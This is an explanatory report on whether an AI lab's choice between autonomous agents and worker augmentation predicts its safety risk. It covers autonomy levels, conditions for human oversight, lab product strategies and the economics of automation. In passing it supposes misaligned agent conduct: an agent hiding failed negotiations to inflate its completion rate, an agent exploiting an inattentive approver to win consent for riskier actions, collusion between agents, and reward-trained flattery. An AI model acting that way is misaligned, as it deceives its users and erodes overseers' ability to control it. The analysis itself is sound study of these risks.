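# Does a lab's choice between autonomous agents and worker augmentation predict its safety risk?

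## What is the difference between building agents and augmenting workers?

AI labs, the companies and institutes that train their own advanced AI models, sell those models in different forms. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. An assistant is a product that helps a person do their own work. Some labs present themselves mainly as builders of agents, while others say they want to augment workers, which means making people better at their jobs instead of doing the jobs for them. Augmentation sounds safer because a person seems to stay in charge. The terms "agent" and "augmentation" cover several different things, so an outsider needs to know what a lab has actually chosen before judging whether the choice indicates how dangerous its work is.

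### One contract, four arrangements

Suppose a manufacturer receives a forty-page contract from a parts supplier. A company lawyer has to check it against the company's playbook (its written list of preferred and forbidden terms), change any unacceptable terms and send it back. The company could use an AI system for this job in at least four ways.

With question answering, the lawyer asks what happens if the parts arrive late, and the AI replies and points to the relevant clause. The lawyer does everything else. With clause-by-clause editing, the AI proposes changes inside the document, and the lawyer accepts or rejects each one. With approval at the end, the AI edits the whole contract and writes the covering email, and the lawyer looks at the finished package once before the AI sends it. With weekly reporting, the AI handles every incoming supplier contract, and the lawyer reads a summary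 on Friday.

Dynamic Business' *Tech Tuesday*, a buyer's guide from November 2026, lists products across this range, from tools that explain contracts in plain English to platforms that approve compliant agreements with no human involved. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), agents already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals.

A product's name is a poor guide to whether it acts autonomously or assists a worker. In *Word*, a Microsoft product announcement, Chauhan (2026) introduced a "Legal Agent" that proposes clause-by-clause tracked changes for a lawyer to review. By October, a customer notice from Microsoft (2026) still had "Legal agent" in its title but used the name "Copilot for Legal" for the same product in its text. Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, reported that when the renamed product went on general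 sale, it also let lawyers delegate broader work, such as tracking deadlines across a whole portfolio of contracts. The product therefore took on more delegated work as a "copilot" than as an "agent", the opposite of what the names suggest. It is more useful to ask separately who acts, how often a person checks, what happens to the value of the worker's labour, and how the lab trained the model.

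### Who takes the action

In question answering and clause-by-clause editing, the lawyer takes every action that matters. The AI may write the words, but the contract doesn't change until the lawyer accepts them. Such a system is called tool AI because it returns information or a proposed plan and leaves every action to a person. (AI safety researchers have long debated whether tools are safer than agents and whether they remain tools.) With approval at the end, the AI edits and sends the contract, and the lawyer authorises it. With weekly reporting, the AI does all three.

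The word "agent" does not reliably distinguish building agents from augmenting workers. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. A program that reads a contract and prints an answer arguably qualifies. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues requires actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone specifying the behaviour in advance. This excludes question answering but fits weekly reporting well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat agency as a matter of degree along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how far the system can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and generality.

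### How often a person checks

Autonomy is how much a system decides and does between human interventions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades it by the role left to the user. The paper illustrates the roles with one request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and varies only the user's part while the model, its software tools and the computer stay the same. An operator plans the research and calls on the AI for search terms or summaries. A collaborator divides the work with the AI and can take over at any point. A consultant gives preferences and feedback while the AI plans and executes. An approver hears from the AI only when it meets an obstacle, such as a login page, or needs consent for a consequential step. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

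On this scale, the lawyer is an operator in question answering and clause-by-clause editing, and an approver when approving the work at the end. A company that gets weekly reports is close to an observer, but it has more influence than an observer would if it can rewrite the AI's instructions after each report.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), researchers also measure autonomy by how well the system performs tasks, or by the role the AI plays. The same product can rank differently on different scales. An excellent AI contract reviewer that stops for user input at every clause would rank high on performance but low on the scale of user roles.

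Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An AI that can only read contracts and flag expiry dates has little agency, though it may run all night unsupervised. One that can edit and sign contracts and send emails has a lot of agency, even if it asks a lawyer before every step. Counting how often the lawyer intervenes would not show what the AI could do if the lawyer stopped intervening.

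Users as well as the lab influence how often that happens. Chauhan describes Microsoft's Legal Agent as letting users apply suggestions "one-by-one or across the document", so a lawyer in a hurry can accept fifty suggestions at once. Some products go further and offer auto-approve, which lets an agent act without asking permission each time.

### Whether the worker's labour gains or loses value

In economics, augmentation is technology that makes a worker's labour more productive or valuable, and automation is a machine taking over a task that a person did. Economists often analyse both with a task model, in which production is a set of tasks, each done by labour or capital, whichever is cheaper. Neither term specifies whether a person or the machine initiates an action.

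In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) compare two AI tools at an imaginary airline. One watches through cameras on a hard hat and directs the wearer so closely that "any kid with a screwdriver" could service an aircraft. People still do the physical work, but the certified mechanic's training no longer earns a premium, because expertise does so only when a valuable activity requires it and few people have it. The other tool recommends tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, who can then take on harder repairs. Even a tool that only makes workers faster has an uncertain effect on pay, since higher output can push down the price of what they make.

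An AI tool that suggests contract edits clause by clause could either help lawyers or replace them. If a paralegal can safely accept its suggestions, the company needs fewer lawyers, even though a human approves every word. An agent that handles routine contracts and reports weekly might still raise the value of a lawyer who is good at the disputes that remain.

Researchers who study AI use define automation and augmentation in their own ways. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) sorts conversations with Anthropic's Claude models into automation, where the user delegates the task, and augmentation, where the user and the AI refine the work together or the user learns from the AI. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) counts a task as open to augmentation only if the technology would still reduce the human labour it requires. A lab can therefore truthfully say that its product augments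 people under one definition even if it doesn't under another.

### How the lab trained the model

Labs first train a language model to predict text and then train it further, for example with reinforcement learning. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe this method, the system observes its environment, acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to choose actions that bring more reward over time.

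A product's interface limits what a model can do directly, but it does not undo what the model learned in training. Suppose a lab has its model negotiate thousands of simulated contracts and rewards it for every signature. The model may learn to give way on liability, because concessions get signatures. If the lab then sold that model as a question-answering product, a lawyer using it would see an assistant, but its advice might still lean toward conceding. Engineers can also turn a model that learned mostly from text into an agent by writing a program that calls it repeatedly and executes its output.

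### When a person has meaningful control

A person has meaningful control of an AI system when they can understand what it is doing, have time to judge it, can spot errors, and can stop or reverse it. Each condition can fail while the others hold. If a lawyer oversees an AI that handles a company's supply contracts, the AI might rewrite a clause by reference to three other documents, so that the lawyer cannot tell what the company now owes. Sixty contracts might arrive for approval an hour before the suppliers' deadline. The AI might cut a supplier's liability from $5 million to $500,000, a clear change that looks harmless to a lawyer who does not know that the parts go into brakes. Or the lawyer might learn of a mistake from Friday's report, when the company is already bound by a contract that the AI agreed to on Tuesday.

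Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct, and fitting intentions. They exclude people who can only observe and people who have only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The four conditions above do not include fitting intentions, which matter in practice. For example, a lawyer whose bonus depends on the number of deals closed may see an error and let it through.

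Philosophical accounts add further requirements. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) sets out two. The first, "tracking", is that the system's behaviour must vary with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The second, "tracing", is that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand its capabilities and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for what it does. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) likewise includes accountability alongside understanding and the ability to intervene. The four conditions leave out accountability, which concerns who should answer for a harm, and cover only whether anyone was in a position to prevent it.

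Frequent approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for control in this sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that a person may approve a decision without being able to evaluate it, and that limited permissions, automated monitoring and tested response procedures can do part of the supervisor's work. A company that receives only weekly reports might still have firm control if its AI can sign only standard contracts under $10,000, each with a two-week right to cancel. A company whose lawyer edits every clause might not have firm control if the lawyer must review three hundred changes in one morning. Microsoft's documentation page *Copilot for Legal* describes all output as "advisory only" and expects users to review everything, but this doesn't ensure that the lawyer has the time or knowledge to do so.

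*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* also observes that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to carry on without it. A company that has let its contract staff go is in roughly that position.

### What counts as a safety risk

Safety risk is the chance and size of serious harm from any of four sources. Misuse is deliberate harm by a person, such as a fraudster using an AI to negotiate with thousands of victims at once. An accident is unintended harm, such as a software fault stripping the safety terms from every contract for a hospital's equipment. Misalignment means a system acts against its developers' or users' intentions, as when an agent hides failed negotiations to keep its completion rate high. Loss of control means people lose the power to make or undo important decisions, either suddenly or over years of growing dependence on AI.

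These sources can reinforce one another. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned agent could exploit an inattentive approver and gradually obtain consent for riskier actions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also describe harms that no system produces alone, including collusion between agents, which is easy to imagine when buyers and suppliers both negotiate through AI.

Lower wages for lawyers are not a safety risk under this definition, even if they matter. A technology can be bad for workers and carry little safety risk, or the other way round. Risk can also come from a lab's internal use of AI, which customers never see. A lab that sells only assistants may still run agents itself, including for AI research.

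### What "predicts" could mean

The weakest claim is that the choice correlates with risk, meaning that labs that build agents are, on average, either more or less dangerous than labs that augment workers. To test this, a researcher needs a defensible way to classify labs and a comparable measure of the risk from each.

A stronger claim is that the choice helps predict risk even when a lab's capability is already known. In a hypothetical group of twelve labs, six have strong models and six have weak ones. Five of the strong labs and one of the weak labs build agents, and the rest augment workers. Every strong lab causes ten serious incidents in a decade and every weak lab causes two, regardless of which approach it chose. The agent builders then average 8.7 incidents and the others 3.3, so the choice predicts risk, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows how strong each lab's models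 are. To support the stronger claim, a researcher has to compare labs of similar capability that chose differently.

A difference in risk between equally capable labs would not show that the choice between agents and augmentation caused it. Cautious executives might prefer augmentation and also spend more on security, and the security could explain the better safety record. Causation could also run the other way. A lab may keep a person in the loop because it finds its models unreliable, and augmentation would then accompany worse models.

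Showing that a lab's choice affects its safety risk requires varying that choice while holding everything else constant. An example from Feng and colleagues suggests one way to do this, which is to give the same model the same job at several levels of autonomy and count the failures. This would isolate the effect of a product's autonomy, but a lab's choice may also change its training methods, customers and internal use, so a researcher would also want to follow labs that switched between building agents and augmenting workers. An insurer could set premiums using a reliable correlation alone, but a government that wants to make labs keep people in the loop needs to know that doing so would reduce the harm.

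## Which labs have chosen augmentation, and what have they built?

Two young American companies, Humans& and Thinking Machines Lab, seem the easiest labs to classify as augmenters, because both have publicly objected to the industry's emphasis on AI that works alone. Humans& had plans but no product when its funding was reported in January 2026. Thinking Machines Lab has released several models since then, and it advertises the newest ones partly for their ability to work unsupervised for long stretches.

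### Humans& and the AI in the group chat

The five founders of Humans& are Georges Harik, Google's seventh employee; Andi Peng, who worked on training Anthropic's Claude models; Eric Zelikman and Yuchen He, who helped develop the Grok chatbot at xAI; and Noah Goodman, a professor of psychology and computer science at Stanford. Bowden (2026) reported in *New AI Startup Humans& Raises $480M Seed at $4.8B Valuation* that the company was three months old when it raised $480 million from investors including Nvidia, Google Ventures and Jeff Bezos. The article's text puts the valuation at $4.48 billion, not the $4.8 billion in its headline. The company had about 20 employees.

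Peng said she had grown uneasy as the industry concentrated on systems that carry out long tasks with nobody involved. She saw this as a push to replace workers with machines, whereas she thinks the two complement each other. Harik's reason was that people achieve almost everything in teams, so AI should help them work together. *On joining humans&* (2026), an essay by a researcher who took a job there, argues that AI should add to human agency "whenever possible" instead of displacing it. It proposes judging a system by whether it helps people reach their stated goals and whether they still feel good about using it days later. It concedes that these measures will be much harder for developers to optimise.

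The founders compared their planned product to a messaging app in which an AI does research and similar jobs inside a conversation among colleagues or friends. They wanted the AI to ask questions and remember the answers. They planned to train it using reinforcement learning over long tasks and with several agents at once.

Labs also use reinforcement learning over long tasks to train agents that work unattended, so training for augmentation would have to differ in what it rewards. If a lab rewards a model for each contract it finishes, stopping to ask the lawyer a question only slows it down. If the lab rewards it for how satisfied the lawyer is with the contract a month later, asking how much delay the company can tolerate may increase the reward. But the second kind of training needs real or simulated lawyers, and a month is a long time to wait for a reward. It could also teach the model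 to flatter, since a lawyer may be satisfied with a bad contract.

OpenAI has already tried something close to the Humans& plan. *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced a pilot on November 13, 2025, in which friends or co-workers could share one conversation with the chatbot. A week later, OpenAI said it was extending the feature to all logged-in users on its free and individual paid plans. *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* later announced that nobody could start or join a new group chat from July 9, 2026. The company said it was simplifying the product and still wanted ChatGPT to become more collaborative. The closure is weak evidence about demand for what Humans& proposed, because low use is only one of many possible explanations.

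### A conversation in slices of 200 milliseconds

In May 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, previewed a system designed to keep people involved while an AI works. The company's *Interaction Models* argues that people drop out of the work, even where they are still needed, because "the interface has no room for them". It quotes another developer's model card (the technical description published with a model), which reported that the model's benefits were less clear when users worked with it live, and that long autonomous runs brought out more of its coding ability.

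Most chatbots take turns with the user. The model receives nothing while the user types, and nothing new while it answers unless the user interrupts. Voice products usually hide this by using a separate program to detect the end of a sentence. Such a product may agree to count someone's push-ups and then stay silent because no sound triggers a response.

The interaction model instead works in short time slices, taking in 200 milliseconds of audio, video or text, generating 200 milliseconds of output, and repeating. Both streams go into a single sequence, so the model can respond to pauses and interruptions. It can speak while the user is speaking, or interrupt when the video shows the user writing a bug. On one test, Thinking Machines Lab measured a delay of 0.40 seconds before the model took its turn, compared with 0.57 to 2.14 seconds for competing systems. On another test, which plays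 recorded speech with interruptions and background talk, the model scored 77.8 and the best competitor scored 54.3.

A model that has to respond several times a second cannot reason for long. When a question needs more thought, the interaction model sends the whole conversation to a second model, which reasons, searches the web and uses other software tools in the background. Its results stream back, and the interaction model brings them into the conversation when they fit what the user is doing. VentureBeat's *Is AI leaving the era of "turn-based" chat?* calls the second model "an asynchronous agent". On BigBench Audio, a test of reasoning about spoken questions, the system's accuracy was 75.7% without the background model and 96.5% with it. The collaborative product therefore relies on a model that works unattended for much of its performance on hard questions.

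Suppose a lawyer uses this system to discuss a supplier's late-delivery clause. The interaction model asks whether "ten days" means working days, while the background model searches the company's other contracts with that supplier. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the lawyer is a collaborator with the interaction model but closer to a consultant to the background model, giving it instructions and seeing the results. If the background model can only search, the lawyer gets wrong answers when it makes mistakes. If it can also send emails, it could accept the supplier's terms while the lawyer is still discussing them. Thinking Machines Lab describes how results return to the user but doesn't describe a step where the user approves tool calls.

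Live conversation probably makes it easier to ask what the system is doing and to stop it. It may also leave less time for judgment, because a spoken answer goes by quickly and is harder to check than a marked-up page. The company's safety work on the preview focused on getting the model to refuse harmful requests in natural speech and to keep refusing over long conversations. The model refused 99% of the written requests in a standard test. That result is relevant to misuse, but it provides little evidence about whether a user would notice the background model going wrong.

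### What Thinking Machines Lab released next

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, its first model with open weights, which anyone can download and run, on July 15, 2026. The announcement, *Inkling* (2026), opens with the company's mission of building "AI that extends human will and judgment". According to the announcement, the company trained the model to operate inside many different agent programs and varied the available tools during training so that the model would not depend on any one set.

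The same announcement includes a demonstration in which Inkling retrained itself. Staff asked for a version that never uses the letter "e", which prompting alone could not reliably produce. Inkling did the rest. It planned the work, generated a test and training data, ran the training through Tinker (the company's platform for customising models), and loaded the resulting weights. The task was harmless, but it involved the same steps as a small AI research project.

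In November, Thinking Machines Lab made autonomy a main selling point of its new model. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes the model as better across the board, "particularly in long-horizon autonomous work". The company had trained it on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. For many of them, it added an AI grader that assessed how the model approached the problem as well as whether the code passed its tests. Inkling 2 Small solved an average of 54.25 out of 69 problems in speeding up code for AI chips, with a ten-hour budget, compared with 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

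*前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, described a further demonstration in which Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B. Inkling 2 Small wrote the evaluation, prepared data, compared training methods and corrected its own errors. The process took 4 hours and 17 minutes, cost $426 and reduced the smaller model's prediction error on unseen data by about 15%. Two weeks after releasing Inkling 2 Small, the lab released Inkling 2 Mini, a version small enough for a laptop. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the lab recommends it especially for tasks such as agentic coding.

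### Whether this is a change of course

Thinking Machines Lab describes its mission in a way that leaves room for both autonomous agents and worker augmentation. *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, the company's July 2026 essay, says that whatever a machine "does reliably on its own, it should do". It also calls for systems that know when to act alone and when to invite oversight, and that earn the right to act for people over time.

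The essay's main argument for human involvement draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek. Much of the knowledge that makes an organisation work is local, unwritten and constantly changing, so no central AI can collect it once and then replace the people who produce it. Chess and mathematics are exceptions because their goals are fixed and easy to state, and no relevant information is hidden. The company therefore wants customers to train models on their own knowledge and keep retraining them. On this view, an agent can augment an organisation even when nobody approves its individual steps, if the organisation's staff have shaped it and keep doing so.

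How far this protects people depends on how quickly their knowledge goes out of date. A lawyer who negotiates with new suppliers in an unstable market keeps learning things that last month's model lacks. A contract playbook that changes once a year is much more like chess. A company could train a model on five years of its lawyers' edits and then need those lawyers only for the annual update. Programmers can also write many of their goals as tests, which may be one reason labs find programming suited to autonomous work. The use of an AI grader in training Inkling 2 Small suggests that passing tests is an incomplete goal even in programming, though the company addressed this with a second AI rather than a person.

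The essay also makes a safety argument. If AI does most valuable work without human input, governments and companies will depend less on people and have less reason to look after them. A lab that sets the values of everyone's AI also becomes a target for anyone who wants power. Both concerns are about losing control over a period of years, and spreading models widely is a plausible response to the second.

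Spreading models widely also makes misuse harder to prevent. The essay accepts that people can reshape a model for bad ends as well as good ones. Thinking Machines Lab initially kept the weights of Inkling 2 Small closed and planned to publish them after outside safety testing. Once an augmentation lab publishes a model's weights, however, it no longer controls how often the model asks for approval, and people who run the model can stop it from asking at all.

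### Labs that state other aims or sell both products

The clearest contrast with augmentation is Mechanize, which Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil launched in April 2025 with the declared aim of enabling the full automation of all work. It supplies AI labs with simulated workplaces and tests for training and evaluating their models, but is not a lab itself. A lab could still train a model in these simulated workplaces and sell it as an assistant that waits for approval.

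The largest labs state aims broad enough to cover either approach. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and commits the company to making it benefit everyone. That definition sounds like automation, but OpenAI's best-known product, ChatGPT, began by answering questions. The company also sells Codex, an agent that writes and tests code. Google DeepMind's mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. In 2025 Google offered both NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents the user supplies, and Jules, which works on code while the programmer does something else.

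Meta and Microsoft use language closer to augmentation. In a July 2025 letter, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" that would help people pursue their own goals, which he contrasted with a central superintelligence that automates all valuable work. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI describes the purpose of AI as making people "collectively the best version of ourselves", and prefers systems that work on particular problems within limits to an unbounded, highly autonomous one. Customers can't learn from either statement whether a given product will ask before it acts, and Microsoft's legal product has already moved toward more delegated work.

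Anthropic sells autonomy and collaboration together. *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) promotes Claude Tag, a product for working with agents as members of a team. Anthropic's customer lesson *What a strong team looks like* recommends that people set the overall goal, keep the most important decisions, and grant autonomy "in proportion to demonstrated reliability, then expand it deliberately". In one of the lesson's exercises, readers mark a job they would not hand to an agent "yet".

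This is very close to Thinking Machines Lab's idea of a system that earns the right to act. Both companies allow human involvement to shrink as the AI proves reliable, so both depend on the quality of that proof. Suppose an agent has handled 200 supplier contracts without a mistake. If the contracts were typical and independent of one another, the agent's true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at a 95% confidence level. At that rate, a company with 5,000 contracts a year could expect about 75 bad ones. If all 200 contracts were for office supplies, the record would also be weak evidence of how the agent would handle contracts for brake parts.

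### One lab, several choices

A lab that sells both agents and augmentation products decides separately what aim to announce, which tasks to train on, what to sell, how often each product asks for approval by default, whether to publish the weights, and how to use its models in its own work. Thinking Machines Lab announced one aim and kept to it, but someone classifying labs by their main release would have called it an augmenter in May 2026 and probably an agent builder in November. A study linking these labels to later incidents could therefore reach different results for the same lab, depending on when it was classified.

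The label is even less informative where one model serves as both assistant and agent. The two products share their training, but their permissions and the frequency of checks can differ, so it makes sense to compare risk product by product. Labs' internal use of their agents needs to be considered separately. When OpenAI launched Codex in May 2025, it said its technical teams had started using it daily, and Anthropic published an account that year of how its teams use Claude Code, its coding agent.

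A lab's emphasis may still affect whether users supervise its models. If a lab focuses on long unattended runs, live use may become slow and awkward, which gives users a reason to stop supervising. The model card that Thinking Machines Lab quoted describes roughly that situation. A lab that works on quick feedback and on letting users interrupt the model could make supervision easy enough for people to keep doing it, even if the lab also sells agents.

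The table compares these choices. Where an entry is "Unknown", the company's product documentation may well contain the answer, and the label does not imply secrecy.

| Company | Stated aim | Main product | Default level of approval | Known internal use of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans& | Strengthen how people work together | AI-assisted group messaging (planned in January 2026) | Unknown | Unknown |
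| Thinking Machines Lab | Extend human will and judgment | Inkling models and the Tinker customisation platform | Whoever runs the downloaded model decides; unknown for the interaction model | Demonstrations of models training models; routine use unknown |
| Mechanize | Enable the full automation of all work | Training environments for AI labs | Not applicable, since its customers are labs | Unknown |
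| OpenAI | Make artificial general intelligence benefit everyone | ChatGPT and Codex | Unknown | Technical teams use Codex |
| Anthropic | Help the world make a safe transition to transformative AI | Claude, including Claude Code and Claude Tag | Unknown; advises customers to expand autonomy as agents prove reliable | Teams use Claude Code |
| Google | Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity | Gemini | Unknown | Unknown |
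| Microsoft | "Humanist superintelligence" that serves people | Copilot | Lawyer accepts or rejects contract edits in the legal product; unknown elsewhere | Unknown |
| Meta | "Personal superintelligence" for each person's own goals | Meta AI assistant | Unknown | Unknown |

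## What does the economics of tasks say about automation and augmentation?

Mechanize wants to automate all work, while Humans& wants AI to add to what people can do. Long before anyone sold a language model, economists compared these two possibilities by asking which tasks machines take over and what happens to the pay of the people who used to do them. Their task model describes precisely when a new technology makes labour more or less valuable. It is relevant to safety only if the value of people's work is connected to their control over machines.

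### How the model divides work between people and machines

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a range of tasks. Making a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, transport and sales. They arrange tasks along a line, from those that suit machines best on the left to those that suit people best on the right. In a company's contract work, copying delivery dates into a calendar would be near the left end, and calming a supplier who is threatening to sue would be near the right.

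The line runs from N − 1 on the left to N, the newest task, on the right, so its length is always 1. The point I marks how far automation has reached. A machine could do any task to the left of I, but only a person can do the tasks to its right.

For each task that a machine could do, the company compares the cost of using the machine with the cost of using a worker. Suppose a paralegal earns $60 an hour and copies the dates from 20 contracts an hour, at a cost of $3 per contract. The company uses software if it costs 10 cents per contract, but leaves the task to the paralegal if the software costs $4. The basic model assumes that machines are cheaper at every task they can do, so they do all the tasks to the left of I and people do the rest.

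The model then gives labour's share of value added, which is the part that goes to workers. Value added is what a company's output is worth minus what it paid other companies for materials and services. In the simplest version, each task takes a fixed share of value added, and labour's share is N − I. If N = 1 and I = 0.4, labour's share is 0.6, or 60 cents of every dollar of value added. If automation raises I to 0.5, the share falls to 0.5. If I instead stays at 0.4 and new tasks raise N to 1.1, the share rises to 0.7. The line then runs from 0.1 to 1.1, because the new tasks have replaced the oldest ones, which machines were doing.

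In the full version, spending also shifts between tasks when their relative costs change. The size of the shift depends on σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a company can use more of one task in place of another. Labour's share is then:

1 / (1 + ((1 − Γ) / Γ) × (r / w)^(1 − σ))

Γ is the share of tasks that labour does, adjusted for productivity. The cost of capital, r, and the wage, w, are also adjusted for productivity. When σ = 1, the formula reduces to Γ, which equals N − I. Acemoglu and Restrepo use an estimate of σ = 0.8. If Γ is 0.6 and w equals r, labour's share is 0.6. If w then doubles, the share rises only to about 0.63, so in this example the division of tasks between labour and capital matters more than their relative cost.

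### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Automation has two opposing effects on the wage bill, the total that companies pay workers. The displacement effect reduces it because workers lose tasks and labour's share of value added falls. The productivity effect increases it because lower costs let companies produce more, so they need more labour for the tasks that people still do. Suppose a company pays workers 60% of its $100 million in annual value added, and automation cuts that share to 50%. The wage bill falls from $60 million to $52.5 million if value added grows to $105 million, but rises to $65 million if value added grows to $130 million.

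The automation that hurts workers most is therefore often mediocre. Acemoglu and Restrepo call it "so-so technology" and give the example of automated customer service, which replaced staff without making the service much better or cheaper. Software that copies contract dates for $2.90 displaces the paralegal just as much as software that does it for 10 cents, but it leaves the company with almost no savings to pay for more work elsewhere.

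New tasks also have a productivity effect, but they raise labour's share instead of lowering it. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this rise in labour's share the reinstatement effect. At the same company, a share of 0.7 would mean a wage bill of $70 million even if value added stayed at $100 million.

This result depends on the model's assumption that people are better than machines at the newest tasks. AI could undermine that assumption. If AI learns new tasks as fast as people do, I and N rise together, and an economy with N = 1.1 and I = 0.5 is back at 0.6. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, analyse an economy in which companies choose whether to develop automation or new tasks. Automation tends to limit itself in this economy because it makes labour cheaper, which reduces the reward for automating more. But if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the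 long run, companies in the model automate every task, which is the future that Mechanize wants.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated the size of the two forces in the United States. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement lowered the demand for labour by about 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.70% a year and the contribution of new tasks fell to 0.35%. The gap reduced demand for labour by about 10% over those three decades.

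Acemoglu and Restrepo made these estimates indirectly. They took the change in each industry's labour share, subtracted what changes in wages and capital costs could explain, and counted any remaining fall as displacement and any remaining rise as new tasks. This works if markets are competitive. If a few companies came to dominate an industry and raised prices, labour's share could fall without any automation, and the method would wrongly count that fall as displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo found support for their estimates in separate measures of automation and new tasks. Their data end in 2017, so the estimates show how earlier machines affected labour, not how language models will.

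### Why only one of five kinds of technology is clearly good for workers

*Tasks At Work* (2025), a survey by Acemoglu, Fredric Kong and Restrepo, distinguishes four kinds of technological change. Acemoglu and colleagues added a fifth, expertise-levelling, in their paper on pro-worker AI. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

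| Kind of technology | Example | Effect on the value of expertise | Clearly pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | No |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric stripper replaces the old one | Could rise or fall | No |
| Automating | A robot installs the cables | Falls | No |
| Expertise-levelling | A device lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen, which once took a lab and a doctor or nurse | Rises for newcomers, may fall for existing experts | No |
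| New task-creating | Fibre-optic networks need people who can plan and install them | Rises | Yes |

Labour-augmenting technology fails the test because of its effect on prices. Suppose an electrician wires ten rooms a day at $50 each and earns $500. With a better tool, the electrician wires fifteen. If every competitor buys the same tool and the price falls to $30 a room, the electrician earns $450 a day despite wiring more rooms.

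New tasks avoid this problem because few people yet have the expertise they require. The third AI tool at the paper's imaginary airline trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Almost nobody does that work now, so the newly trained mechanics take no one's job. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

Even so, new work does not always pay well or go to the people who need it. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, but most were in warehousing and delivery, where the work is quick to learn and pay is low. After 1980, automation in the United States mostly displaced factory and office workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that required more education.

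### Why companies might automate too much

Acemoglu and colleagues believe that several market failures discourage companies from buying pro-worker tools and labs from selling them, even if the tools raise productivity.

Managers may gain from automation even when it makes the company less productive. Workers whose knowledge is essential can earn more than they would elsewhere, and replacing them moves that extra pay to shareholders. Suppose a company has value added of $100 million, with $70 million going to workers and $30 million to shareholders. Automation cuts value added to $95 million and workers' pay to $60 million. Shareholders then receive $35 million, $5 million more than before, even though the company's value added has fallen by $5 million. Managers in a dispute with a union have a further reason to automate, since it makes them less dependent on union members.

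Developers respond to what their customers want. They also face path dependence, meaning that past choices make some future choices easier than others. A lab that has already built automation software and a sales team for it can launch another such product quickly, while a pro-worker tool might take years. Start-ups often follow the large labs because they hope to sell to them. Speakers at a panel covered by MIT Sloan warned that AI systems become much harder to redesign once many people have adopted them.

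Acemoglu and colleagues also blame ideology. Researchers have long treated artificial general intelligence as the field's highest goal. In an interview for Axios' *Tech industry "gripped" by sci-fi vision of AI* (2026), Acemoglu described a "replacing humans agenda" with a lot of support from science fiction.

The evidence that the market underinvests in pro-worker AI is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist and that they rely on anecdotes. In one version of their paper, they write that market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI, but in another version's abstract they write that these failures "may lead to underinvestment". In *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap*, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) write that AI patents overwhelmingly emphasize replacing tasks, which they attribute to rewards for cutting costs. A market failure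 could explain this emphasis, but so could automation being more profitable.

The argument for pro-worker AI also depends on how reliable AI is. Acemoglu and colleagues observe that an automation tool has to be almost flawless, whereas a tool that assists an expert can make mistakes and still be useful. This advantage shrinks as AI becomes more reliable. An assistant that makes mistakes is also only useful if the expert can recognise them, and whether experts can do so is a question about control that remains open in the economics.

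Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, describe a different market failure, in which owners lose as well as workers. A company that lays off workers keeps all the savings, but most of the resulting fall in consumer spending hurts other companies. For example, ten companies of equal size might each be able to save $1 million by automating, while each company's layoffs reduce the ten companies' combined profits by $2 million, spread equally. Each company gains $1 million by automating and loses only $200,000 from its own layoffs, so all ten automate. Together they save $10 million and lose $20 million. This problem would disappear if the workers quickly found equally good jobs, so its importance depends on how fast new tasks appear.

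### The Turing Trap

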